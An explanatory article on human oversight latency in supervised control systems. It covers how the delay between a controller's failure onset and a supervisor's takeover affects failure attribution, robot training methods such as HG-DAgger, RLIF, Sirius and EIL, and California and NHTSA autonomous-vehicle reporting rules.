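# Human Oversight Latency and the Attribution of Failures in Supervised Control Systems

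## What the record shows when a supervisor corrects a controller late

In supervised control, an automated system (the controller) does a job while a person (the supervisor) watches and can step in. The controller may be the driving system of a car, the program that moves a robot arm, or an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found such jobs in chemical plants and nuclear power stations, on aircraft and ships, in urban rapid transit and in the remote handling of robots in the deep ocean. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) splits the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience.

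A supervisor usually corrects a controller's failure some time after it began. The onset is the first moment when the controller was failing. The intervention is the supervisor's correction, usually called a takeover in a vehicle. The time between them is the oversight latency. The intervention is clear in a log because control passes to the supervisor, but the onset usually leaves no trace. Anyone who uses the log therefore has to choose a recorded failure time, which is the time given for the failure in a log, report or training label. That choice can be wrong by the entire latency.

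### One failure, from onset to log entry

Take a robot that follows a path and acts ten times a second. The figures are invented.

| Step | Time since onset | What happens | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0 s | The robot starts to drift | A robot action |
| 46 | 0.6 s | The drift becomes visible | A robot action |
| 53 | 1.3 s | The supervisor notices | A robot action |
| 60 | 2.0 s | The supervisor takes over | A human action |

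The latency is 2 seconds. A log that marks only step 60 leaves 20 failing actions, steps 40 to 59, recorded as normal. This delay is plausible. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) reports an average reaction time of 2 seconds for the person supervising its robot arm, or about 15 of that slower robot's actions.

The onset of a failure is harder to identify than the table suggests. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. The researchers planned where the robot would get into trouble and replayed the same recorded run to everyone, so they knew more about the failure than any real supervisor would. They still had to choose a reference moment, and they chose the point at which the robot had been stuck for ten seconds. They could reasonably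 have chosen the moment it first stopped moving, or the bad turn before that.

Between an error's onset and the point when it becomes visible, even a perfect observer would see nothing wrong. Some errors are too small to spot until they add up. In AI agents, this period can last for most of the run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent's log, or trajectory, as the sequence of its reasoning steps, tool calls and their results. According to the paper, in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can carry on and deliver a wrong answer. This is a silent failure, meaning that the controller doesn't signal the error and the supervisor has to notice it. Some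 vehicles do signal trouble, using a takeover request that asks the driver to take control.

Once a problem is visible, the supervisor must be watching to notice it. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, point out that a person who trains a robot by correcting it must stay vigilant through an unknown number of runs, which can be exhausting, and then react fast enough when the robot needs correcting.

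Next the supervisor decides whether the behaviour calls for a correction, and people apply different tests. Ablett and colleagues describe an expert who steps in when they judge that the robot has reached a "point of no return". In *HG-DAgger* (2018), a method for training a controller from human corrections, the expert takes over when they see that the controller has entered an unsafe region and hands control back once it is safe. The eight people who supervised simulated robots for *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to step in when progress stalled. The same drift could meet these tests at different steps.

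The physical act and the log entry come last. For each step, Liu and colleagues' system stores the robot's situation, the action, the task reward and a flag for who acted. In the example, the flag is "robot" up to step 59 and "human" from step 60. A vehicle log records the same kind of switch, from automated to manual control, as a disengagement. The flag correctly identifies who was in control, but it doesn't indicate whether the robot was doing well.

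### Why the correction comes late

The first 0.6 seconds of the 2-second delay in the example pass before anyone could have seen the drift. The other 1.4 seconds can come from three sources.

The supervisor was slow to notice the drift, which accounts for the 0.7 seconds between steps 46 and 53. They were either looking elsewhere or looking at the robot without yet recognising the drift.

Slow action by the supervisor may explain the 0.7 seconds between steps 53 and 60. After deciding to intervene, the supervisor still has to reach the controls, work out what to do with them and do it.

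The same delay could also be deliberate. The supervisor may have noticed the drift and been ready to intervene, but waited to see whether the robot would correct itself. One participant in the tunnel study, who had moderate robotics experience, reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Jiang and colleagues found that experienced supervisors generally gave the robot more time than novices did. One experienced supervisor regretted intervening when they did because the robot had seemed about to correct itself.

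In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), human experts supervised a simulated car and sometimes corrected it late. Sometimes the expert did not react in time, and sometimes the expert watched a mistake develop slowly and waited to see if the car would recover. In a few cases the correction came too late to prevent a crash.

How long people are willing to wait also depends on what they expect of the machine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes, 64 times each. The arm was set to succeed on 75% of placements for half of them and on 25% for the other half. When the arm took its normal, efficient route, people stopped the better robot with about 14% of its path still to go and the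 worse one with under 5% to go. The researchers had expected the reverse, that people would trust the better robot and correct it later. They suggest that people held the better robot to a high standard and gave the worse one the "benefit of the doubt". They arrived at that explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested, but the pattern is a problem for any method that subtracts one standard delay from every intervention.

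Zhu and colleagues turn lateness into a formula. They assume that the supervisor keeps a private running score in which each action has a cost, c, and that only the latest stretch of actions, w steps long, counts. The supervisor intervenes at step t when

c(t − w) + … + c(t) > α

where α is the supervisor's threshold. Suppose that w is 30, that every drifting action costs 1 and that every other action costs nothing. A supervisor with a threshold of 20 then steps in at step 60, when the total would reach 21. A threshold of 10 brings the correction forward to step 50. A single very costly action can also cross the threshold at once, which is how the formula handles emergencies.

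In this model, a distracted supervisor and an attentive one who trusts the robot to recover both have a high α. Using one number for both is convenient for training a robot, but neither that number nor the log distinguishes inattention from patience. Zhu and colleagues ask the experts to grade each intervention on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or that the expert could no longer prevent. The grades show how far the error had gone, but not why the expert let it go that far.

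### Corrections with no failure behind them

A supervisor may also act before anything has failed. Ablett and colleagues describe the expert's task as predicting a failure and intervening to prevent it. These predictions can be wrong. In the shape-placing experiment, people corrected about 10% of the placements that the better robot would have got right, and about 2% of those that the worse robot would have got right. In the tunnels, novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other participants, who intervened closer to the planned failure.

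A correction that looks justified may still be no better than what the robot was doing. *Q-OIL* estimated how well the task would go after the human's action and after the robot's. The human's action scored higher in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so the robot's was at least as good in roughly a third to a half of them. An intervention is therefore stronger evidence that a person was dissatisfied than that the controller was failing. If the robot in the example had been on course all along and a nervous supervisor had taken over at step 60, placing the failure at step 40 would wrongly label 20 good actions as bad.

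When a supervisor fails to make a needed correction, the record has no entry for it. In the shape-placing experiment, people missed about 11% of the worse robot's impending failures and about 3% of the better robot's. Some learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval. Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more harmful than needless ones, because a needless correction still shows the robot the right goal, while a missed one can teach it that a failure was correct behaviour.

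### What depends on where the failure goes

The step at which the failure is recorded determines which actions are blamed for it. If it is recorded at step 60, an engineer looking for the fault will study what the robot saw and did around then, when it was already well off course. The cause lies 20 actions earlier, in a part of the log where nothing draws attention to it.

The step at which the record starts the failure also affects who is blamed. Suppose the robot hits a post at step 63. If the record starts the failure at step 60, the robot appears to have run normally until a human took control and crashed it three steps later. If the record starts the failure at step 40, the human took over a robot that had been going wrong for 2 seconds, visibly for 1.4 of them. Whether those 1.4 seconds put the supervisor at fault is a separate legal and moral question, but a reader of the first record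 would have no reason to ask it.

The third consequence is for training, and it depends on how the controller learns. In imitation learning, a controller learns by copying an expert's actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, adjusts the controller until its choices match the expert's in a set of recorded situations. Ablett and colleagues explain that a controller trained this way reaches situations the expert never demonstrated and fails there. DAgger addresses this by letting the controller run and having the expert label the situations it reached with the right action. People find this hard to do after the fact because they cannot feel the effect of the action they are prescribing. Intervention-based methods instead let the expert take the controls during the run.

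In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to choose the actions that lead to the most reward over time. It needs no expert to copy, but someone has to define the reward explicitly. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) contrasts this with imitation learning, where an expert's supervision guides the controller.

Both approaches run into credit assignment, the problem of deciding which earlier actions a later reward, penalty or correction refers to. A correction at step 60 indicates that the expert objected to something the robot did, but not when the robot did it. Zhu and colleagues note that a longer delay makes the problem worse, because the robot takes more actions before the expert takes control, and some of them may have been safe.

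The labels on steps 40 to 59 then feed straight into what the robot learns. Liu and colleagues train with a weighted form of behaviour cloning, which maximises the sum, over recorded steps, of

w × log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the controller picks action a in situation s, and w is the weight of that step. If the 20 drifting actions carry the same weight as any other robot action, training makes the robot more likely to drift. If their weight is zero, training ignores them. A reinforcement learner can go further and push the robot away from them. In a comparison that Liu and colleagues ran, such a learner received 1 for completing the task, 0.25 for each state in which the human was in control and −0.25 for each state just before an intervention. Which states count as "just before" is the placement question again.

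Some methods avoid labelling those steps. *HG-DAgger* collects expert data only while the expert is in control, so it has no expert actions to copy from steps 40 to 59. The delay can still limit what the robot learns. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes control just before impact, the robot learns to avoid hitting trees but may never learn to stay on the path.

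There are four main rules for choosing the recorded failure time. The first records the failure at the intervention, which is step 60 in the example. The second, the fixed-window rule, treats a set number of actions before the intervention as failing, so a window of 15 would cover steps 45 to 59. The third estimates when the failure began, with a measure of its uncertainty, such as a probability for each earlier step that the failure began there. The fourth, the decisive-step rule, places the failure at the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success.

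## The view that the failure should be recorded at the intervention

The simplest of the four rules records the failure at the intervention, where the log already has an entry, so nobody has to work out when the drift began. In the example of the drifting robot, the failure is recorded at step 60, when the supervisor took the controls.

The main argument for this rule is that the takeover is the only event in the sequence that everyone can observe. Two engineers with the same log will agree that control changed hands at step 60, but they may well disagree about when the failure began. That was open to dispute even in the tunnel study, where the researchers had planned the failures.

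Recording the failure at the takeover also avoids having to guess when it began. Anyone who back-dates a failure has to decide how far, and going too far marks sound actions as bad. A person could instead correct the run step by step, but this is slow. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second task at 20 actions a second gives 600 situations to label per run.

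In training, a reinforcement learner already has a way of passing a penalty back to earlier actions, so its designer may not need to move the recorded failure back by hand.

### California's disengagement reports

California based a public record on this rule. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected and published disengagement reports from companies that tested autonomous vehicles on public roads. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement in a car with a test driver as switching off the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the driver to take "immediate manual control". For a driverless car, the definition covered switch-offs required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

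Companies reported once a year. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, whether a driver was present, who initiated it (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and the cause in plain language. They also gave each vehicle's monthly mileage in autonomous mode, so readers could calculate a disengagement rate.

None of this showed when a failure began. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) lists nine fields in the 2023 data, including a date but no time of day. The descriptions could have supplied the timing, but the 6,584 reports contained only 312 different descriptions, each used for 21 events on average.

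Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, analysed 14,282 disengagement reports released between 2014 and 2020. Test drivers started more than 80% of the disengagements, and more than 75% stemmed from errors in the vehicle's perception, mapping, planning or control. This gives some support for treating a takeover as a sign of failure, although the causes came from the companies' own descriptions. Some entries don't show whether the car was doing anything wrong, such as one from Uber in March 2018 that reads "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion".

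When the vehicle switches itself off, the record can be much closer to the failure. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2021 crash in which a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign. A diagnostic function had apparently treated a harmless rounding difference as a location error and shut down the driving system. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of this disengagement, which was itself the failure, or very nearly so.

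California has since dropped these reports under new rules, which the DMV announced on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". That description is broader than the old legal text, which required companies to report only disengagements tied to a failure or a safety need. Entries like Uber's suggest that companies reported more than the text required.

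Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies testing with a driver must file monthly reports that include each takeover in which the driver responded to a malfunction that stopped the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. The requirement starts 120 days after the rules take effect, or around August 26, 2026, based on the April 28 effective date given in TÜV Rheinland's *USA* notice.

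A takeover still triggers the report, but a purely precautionary one no longer does. Companies must now give a time of day as well as a date. However, the rule requires only one time, that of "the occurrence", and doesn't distinguish the malfunction from the takeover. The DMV may also request sensor, speed and braking data from up to 30 seconds before the event. An investigator could use these data to look for when the malfunction began, but they are not part of the routine report.

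The new rules also require reports of some events that don't depend on a test driver's judgement. One is hard braking, which the California State Assembly paper describes as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. This requirement applies on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The same braking by the car would be recorded the same way whether the test driver was nervous or patient.

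### HG-DAgger: training on what the human did next

In robot learning, *HG-DAgger* avoids dating the failure by training only on the human's actions after the takeover. At each step, a switch g determines whose action the vehicle carries out:

action = g × (human's action) + (1 − g) × (controller's action)

The human sets g to 1 when taking over and back to 0 when returning control. In the robot example, the training data from this run would start at step 60.

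This design was meant to get better actions from the human. The original DAgger method may pass control back and forth at random, which disturbs a person's steering, so *HG-DAgger* gives the human uninterrupted control. In its driving test, a car had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Controllers trained with HG-DAgger needed less data and drove more like a person than those trained with DAgger or behaviour cloning.

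One part of the method uses the takeover to mark danger. The controller consists of several neural networks, and the spread of their answers measures its "doubt". The system logs the doubt at every takeover and averages the last quarter of the entries to set a safety threshold. In the robot example, it would log the doubt at step 60, after 20 steps of drift. If doubt rises as the robot moves into unfamiliar situations, a late takeover sets the threshold too high, and the system counts the early part of a drift as safe. A footnote in the paper rules out the method where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to danger.

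Mandlekar and colleagues argue that leaving out the robot's own actions is also risky, because the retrained robot can change so much that it makes new mistakes. Their method keeps those actions and trains the robot to copy them alongside the human's, in equal numbers. If the example run began at step 0, a third of its 60 robot actions are drift, so drift makes up a sixth of what the robot copies from that run. On two simulated tasks, threading a rod through a hole and loading a coffee machine, the method still beat alternatives that learned from the same kind of interventions. The benefit of keeping the robot's actions evidently outweighed the harm of copying some bad ones on those tasks, though a log with a more accurate onset might have avoided that harm.

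### RLIF: treating the takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses interventions as the reward signal for reinforcement learning, so nobody has to define a reward for the task itself. The action just before an intervention receives −1, and every other action receives 0.

The method assumes that spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A controller that copies the driver learns to brake hard, but one that tries to avoid interventions can learn to stay out of such situations.

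For this to work, supervisors must be more likely to intervene when the controller acts badly. In the simulated tests, a program played the supervisor and intervened with a high probability, such as 95%, when

Q(s, supervisor's action) > Q(s, controller's action) + δ

Q(s, a) is the supervisor's estimate of how well things will go after action a in situation s, and δ is how much worse the controller's action must be before the supervisor objects. Otherwise, the program intervened with the remaining probability, here 5%. A second version intervened at random moments, so the timing carried no information.

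| Simulated task | RLIF, interventions based on judgement | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 |

The scores are averages over supervisors of three skill levels, and 100 is the score of a reference expert. Timing mattered most when the supervisor was bad at the task. In the walking task, with a supervisor who scored about 20, RLIF reached 103 with judged interventions and 19 with random ones. In hopping, random timing still gave 91 on average, so much of the success must have come from something other than timing, perhaps the human actions and starting data that RLIF also trains on.

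The simulated supervisor reacted to the controller's current action, with no oversight latency. These results support the claim that a takeover carries information, but they don't test late takeovers. Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, the arm fit a peg into a tight hole on every attempt. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth 95% of the time. The person must have reacted with some delay in both tasks, but neither test varied that delay.

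There is also a theoretical guarantee. It limits how far the trained controller falls short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(J, A) + δε / (1 − γ)

J is the shortfall of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement, and A is the shortfall of the supervisor's own actions. ε measures how often the controller's choices differ from those two policies, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The matching limit for DAgger has A in place of the minimum, so a supervisor who judges well but acts badly does less damage under RLIF than under DAgger. The proof again assumes a supervisor who reacts at once.

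Robot-learning research in 2026 still trains on human takeovers, but more cautiously. Two methods also estimate something that the takeover alone does not show. *Q-OIL* scores the human's action against the robot's, and Zhu and colleagues model how much error the supervisor tolerated before acting.

### How much blame reaches the onset

In the robot example, RLIF gives a penalty of 1 to step 59. With a discount of 0.99, the share of that penalty that reaches an earlier step s is

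0.99^(59 − s)

Step 40, where the drift began, receives 0.99^19, or about 0.83. Step 39, the last sound action, receives about 0.82. Step 30, a sound action taken one second before the drift, receives 0.99^29, or about 0.75. The blame decreases gradually towards the start of the run, with no jump at the onset of the drift.

A steeper discount doesn't solve the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, step 40 receives about 0.14 of the penalty and step 30 about 0.05. The ratio between them is larger, but little of the penalty reaches the onset, so a single trajectory hardly separates the bad action from the sound ones before it.

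Given many trajectories, a reinforcement learner can distinguish the sound action from the faulty one, because it estimates the average outcome of each action. Suppose 100 runs pass through the situation at step 30, and the robot acts soundly there every time. At step 40 it drifts in 20 of the runs, and the supervisor takes over at step 60 in each of those. In the other 80 it stays on course and nobody intervenes. The action at step 30 then carries an average penalty of about 0.15, which is 20% of the 0.75 it would carry if every run led to a takeover. At step 40, the penalty is 0.83 for drifting and 0 for staying on course. This difference lets the learner correct its behavior at step 40, although no one labelled that step as the failure.

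This also makes the method fairly tolerant of delay. If the supervisor took 4 seconds instead of 2, the share reaching step 40 would fall from 0.83 to about 0.68, but the drifting action would still come out worse than the alternative.

The comparison needs runs in which the robot tried something else in a similar situation, and the learner must be able to recognise the similarity. Delay can also introduce an error that more data won't remove. Suppose the supervisor decides to intervene at step 53, and the robot starts to correct itself at step 56. The takeover still comes at step 60, so the penalty falls on a step in which the robot was recovering. If this happens regularly, the robot learns that recovering after it has begun to drift does little to avoid the penalty.

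### Whose caution the takeover rate measures

The main objections to the rule are that it leaves the failing steps before the takeover looking normal and that the number of takeovers depends on the supervisor's caution as well as the controller's quality. Suppose two companies each drive their cars 10,000 miles, and each company's cars make 10 errors that need a takeover. One company's drivers take over only for those errors, while the other's also take over 30 times as a precaution. The second company reports four times as many takeovers even though its cars are equally good.

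The California data may contain this effect. Ward reviews earlier studies in which, up to 2019, vehicle-initiated disengagements became rarer with experience while driver-initiated ones remained frequent. The usual explanation is that drivers didn't trust the cars, but they may also have been catching silent failures, and it is hard to tell the two apart from the reports.

More training data won't necessarily correct for a supervisor's caution either. Occasional mistaken interventions fall on good and bad actions alike and tend to average out, but a consistent habit does not. If a supervisor always stops the robot near walls, even at a safe distance, RLIF will train it to keep away from walls.

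A defender of the rule can reply that the intervention time is the right thing to store because anyone can later use it to back-date the failure by whatever method they prefer. A log that keeps only the adjusted time loses the original observation. With intervention times recorded, the controller can learn in training from comparisons between runs, and a designer may even want it to respect the supervisor's caution.

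This is a good reply for storage and large-scale training, but it doesn't help an investigator who has to explain a single crash. The investigator usually has one log and no set of similar runs in which the controller acted differently, and so still has to determine separately when the failure began.

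## The view that the failure should be moved back by a fixed window

The fixed-window rule allows for the supervisor's delay by treating a set number of actions before every takeover as failing. These actions make up the pre-intervention window. Whoever applies the rule chooses one window length for the whole log.

Applying a fixed window takes almost no work, because the log already records the takeover time and nobody has to watch the run again to judge when it went wrong. The result is also easy to check, because two engineers who use the same window will mark the same actions even if they disagree about when the drift began.

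The window's length doesn't have to be exact either. In the example of the robot that drifts from step 40 until the takeover at step 60, a 15-step window leaves only five failing actions unmarked, steps 40 to 44. A 30-step window covers all 20 failing actions, but it also marks ten sound actions, steps 30 to 39, as failing.

If the latency is L steps and the window is n steps, the number of wrongly marked actions is

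|L − n|

Without a window, the error is L. A window shorter than 2L, which is 40 steps in the example, therefore reduces the error.

Anyone who borrows a window from another system should convert it to seconds first. The robot in the example takes 20 actions in 2 seconds, while Liu and colleagues' robot arm takes about 15. A 2-second window would therefore fit the example exactly, but copying the 15-action window produces the five-action error.

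### Sirius: leaving the last 15 actions out of training

Liu and colleagues built the rule into Sirius, their system for retraining a robot arm while it works under supervision. They needed a way to identify bad robot actions without relying on the outcome, because the supervisor rescued every run and all the runs in the log ended in success.

Sirius sorts the recorded actions into four classes: human demonstrations from before the robot started work, human interventions, the 15 robot actions before each intervention, and all other robot actions. The training weight of an action in class c is

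w = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the class's share of the log and P*(c) is the share that the designers want it to have in training. Liu and colleagues set P* to one half for interventions and zero for pre-intervention actions. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and the other robot actions get what is left. For a log with invented shares, the weights would be:

| Class | Share of log | Share in training | Weight |
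|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Human interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-intervention actions | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

If the window is too long, Sirius loses some good training data but does not teach the robot that those actions were wrong. A window that is too short does more direct harm. In the example, steps 40 to 44 would count as ordinary robot actions, and the robot would learn to copy them.

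Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg and hanging a tool on a hook, and on two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds of work and retraining, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four. They report gains of 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot over the best existing methods.

This result can't be attributed to the window alone. A rival method from Mandlekar and colleagues also gives extra weight to interventions but puts all other actions in a single class. Sirius improves on it both by discarding the pre-intervention actions and by preserving the demonstrations' share.

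An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributed, gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues retrained the robot on first-round data from the simulated tasks and treated the pre-intervention actions like any other robot actions. The robot's success rate fell, so leaving these actions out had helped. In the invented log, the same change would raise the weight of the pre-intervention actions from 0 to about 0.43.

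Liu and colleagues based the window length of 15 on the average reaction time they observed in their operator. They tried no other length, so the ablation does not show that 15 was the right number. They acknowledge that the results may reflect the skill, familiarity with the system and risk tolerance of the one person who supervised each task.

### Expert Intervention Learning: marking the window as bad

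Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) goes further and trains the robot to avoid the actions inside the window. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) and extended it in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). They assume that an expert who doesn't intervene finds the robot's behaviour good enough, so the parts of a run without interventions are also informative.

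The robot learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action a in situation s and always picks the cheapest action. Training tries to satisfy three conditions:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the robot's actions before the window
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's actions inside the window
- Q(s, human's action) < Q(s, any other action) while the human is in control

B is the cost that separates good enough actions from bad ones, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. When an action breaks a condition, the penalty equals the distance by which it misses. For example, an action inside the window with a cost of −0.3 adds a penalty of 0.3, while one with a cost of 0.2 adds nothing.

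In the drifting-robot example, a 15-step window would push the costs of steps 45 to 59 above zero and those of steps 0 to 44 to zero or below. The robot would learn that the first five drifting actions were good enough. With a 30-step window, it would learn that ten sound actions were bad. This second mistake is worse here than in Sirius, which would only have ignored those ten actions.

Spencer and colleagues also used a window of 15 steps, but they chose it because their robot, a one-tenth-scale car, planned that far ahead, or about 3 metres. By the time the car reached a bad position, its planner had usually been evaluating that position for 15 steps. They judged the expert's reaction time to be much shorter. The match with Sirius is a coincidence, since the Sirius window allows for slow human reactions.

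Their case for using the steps before a takeover at all is partly theoretical. They show that a robot trained only on the human's corrections, as in *HG-DAgger*, can copy the recoveries perfectly and still be very bad at avoiding the situations that require them.

The test with the real car and a human expert gave a mixed result. The car had to learn to make a right turn without hitting anything:

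| Method | Human-controlled steps needed | Total steps needed | Jerkiness of final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Behaviour cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions in half as many total steps as EIL, but EIL ended up with much smoother steering. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to EIL counting smooth stretches as good and the swerves just before a takeover as bad. HG-DAgger uses neither kind of feedback, so the comparison doesn't show how much the window contributed.

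In simulation, EIL performed better than all the alternatives and needed fewer steps. But the simulated expert was never late, because it took over as soon as the cost of the robot's action crossed a threshold. These tests therefore can't show whether the window corrects well for human lateness.

Another test used a driving game in which the simulated expert often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. Both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues think this indicates how a novice supervisor might affect training. A fixed window offers no protection against inconsistent takeovers, because it moves every takeover back by the same amount.

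### Backtracking: rewriting the actions before the takeover

Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Interventions using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, use the window to estimate what the controller should have done. Their backtracking algorithm works as follows:

1. While the controller drives, the algorithm keeps the last M situations and actions in a queue and drops the oldest as each new one arrives.
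2. When the expert takes over at step t, the algorithm replaces each action in the queue with a value between the action at step t − M and the expert's correction.
3. It adds these rewritten steps to the training data, along with the expert's own actions, and empties the queue.

Bi and colleagues don't specify the form of the interpolation. With a straight line, the new action j steps before the takeover would be

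correction + (j / M) × (action at t − M − correction)

Suppose the robot in the example was steering straight at step 30, and at step 60 the supervisor steers left by 0.6. With M set to 30, the label for step 45 becomes a left turn of 0.3. This is sensible because the robot was less far off course then and needed a gentler correction. But the label for step 39 becomes a left turn of 0.18, even though going straight was right there.

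If the window is too short, the robot can learn to continue the drift. With M set to 15, the line starts at step 45, when the robot is already drifting. If it was steering right by 0.2 then, steps 45 to 48 would still steer right after the rewriting. The algorithm assumes that the action at t − M was desirable, so M has to be longer than the latency, which means at least 21 in the example.

Bi and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car travelled at 50 kilometres per hour in a town with 80 other vehicles, and the expert intervened only when the car seemed likely to crash or leave its lane. In one series of images, the car is already out of its lane in the first, but the expert doesn't act until the fourth.

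The controller first learned from 30 minutes of recorded driving, then from new data after each 15-minute test drive. The researchers compared backtracking with training on all the data and with training on the expert's corrections alone. Backtracking increased how long and how far the car could drive without an intervention. Some of this improvement may come from having more data. With the simpler of the two controllers tested, each intervention supplied an average of 23 frames under backtracking and 17 when only the corrections were used.

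The best results came from combining backtracking with another way of dealing with delay. In this design, one part of the controller predicts where the car should be k frames later, and another chooses the action to get it there. A late correction disturbs the car's path for a while, but the car is likely to be back on course k frames later, so its position then is still a good target. Bi and colleagues tried five values of k from 1 to 15 frames, and 5 frames (1.25 seconds) worked best.

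They report no similar comparison for M and don't say what value they used. At 50 kilometres per hour and four frames a second, the car covers about 3.5 metres per frame, so an error of three frames moves the start of the rewriting by about 10 metres.

### What later methods kept

Sirius, which came after both methods, still treats the period before each takeover as suspect. Liu and colleagues cite *Learning from Interventions* as evidence that supervisors respond with a delay, but they replaced its cost conditions with a weight of zero. They also dropped action rewriting, so Sirius does not require a guess about what the robot should have done.

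*RLIF*, from 2023, reduced the window to a single action. Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept a longer window, but their method can count some actions inside it as worse than others, so a sound action need not be blamed along with the bad one that follows it. Both methods still treat the period before a takeover as informative, but neither assumes that every action in a fixed window was equally bad. Researchers have also tested 5-step and 30-step windows against other rules, and the results bear on whether allowing for the delay trains a better controller.

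### One length for every takeover

A single window works well if latencies are similar, and much less well if they vary. Suppose a log contains three takeovers, with latencies of 10, 20 and 60 steps. The number of wrongly marked actions depends on the window:

| Window | Latency of 10 | Latency of 20 | Latency of 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| 15 steps | 5 | 5 | 45 | 55 |
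| 20 steps | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 30 steps | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 |

Even the best fixed window removes less than half of the error. That window is 20 steps, the median latency, rather than the mean of 30 steps, which one very late takeover raised. If a few slow responses also raised the average reaction time used to set Sirius's window, a shorter window would have produced fewer wrong labels.

The variation can be far greater than in this table. In the 10 to 20 seconds that the participant in the tunnel study waited for the robot to free itself, a robot like the one in the example would have taken 100 to 200 actions. A 15-step window would mark only the last 15.

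The right window length may also change as the controller improves. Liu and colleagues expect supervisors to change their intervention patterns as the robot learns, yet Sirius uses the same window in every round. Wang and colleagues found that people stopped a more reliable robot earlier in its movement than an unreliable one. If supervisors in other settings behave the same way, a window that fits the first round of training will be too long by the last.

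This rule handles precautionary takeovers even worse. When nothing was wrong, L is zero, so the rule introduces a labeling error for every action in the window. The estimates in *Q-OIL* suggest that such takeovers may be common.

The right length also depends on how the designer uses the window. A slightly overlong window does less harm in Sirius than in EIL, and backtracking needs a window longer than the latency, so no single length would suit all three, even with the same supervisor and robot.

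### Windows in crash reporting

Crash statistics also use fixed windows, but these are measured back from the crash rather than from the takeover. An automated system may switch off just before an impact, or the driver may switch it off while trying to avoid one. A company that counted only crashes in which the system was still on at impact would leave these crashes out.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, uses a 30-second window. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (effective June 16, 2025) requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads if the driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The order covers both systems that do all the driving and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. NHTSA describes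 the same limit in a 2026 supporting document.

The window is only one of the conditions for reporting a crash. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For systems that do all the driving, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing, and companies report many less serious crashes monthly.

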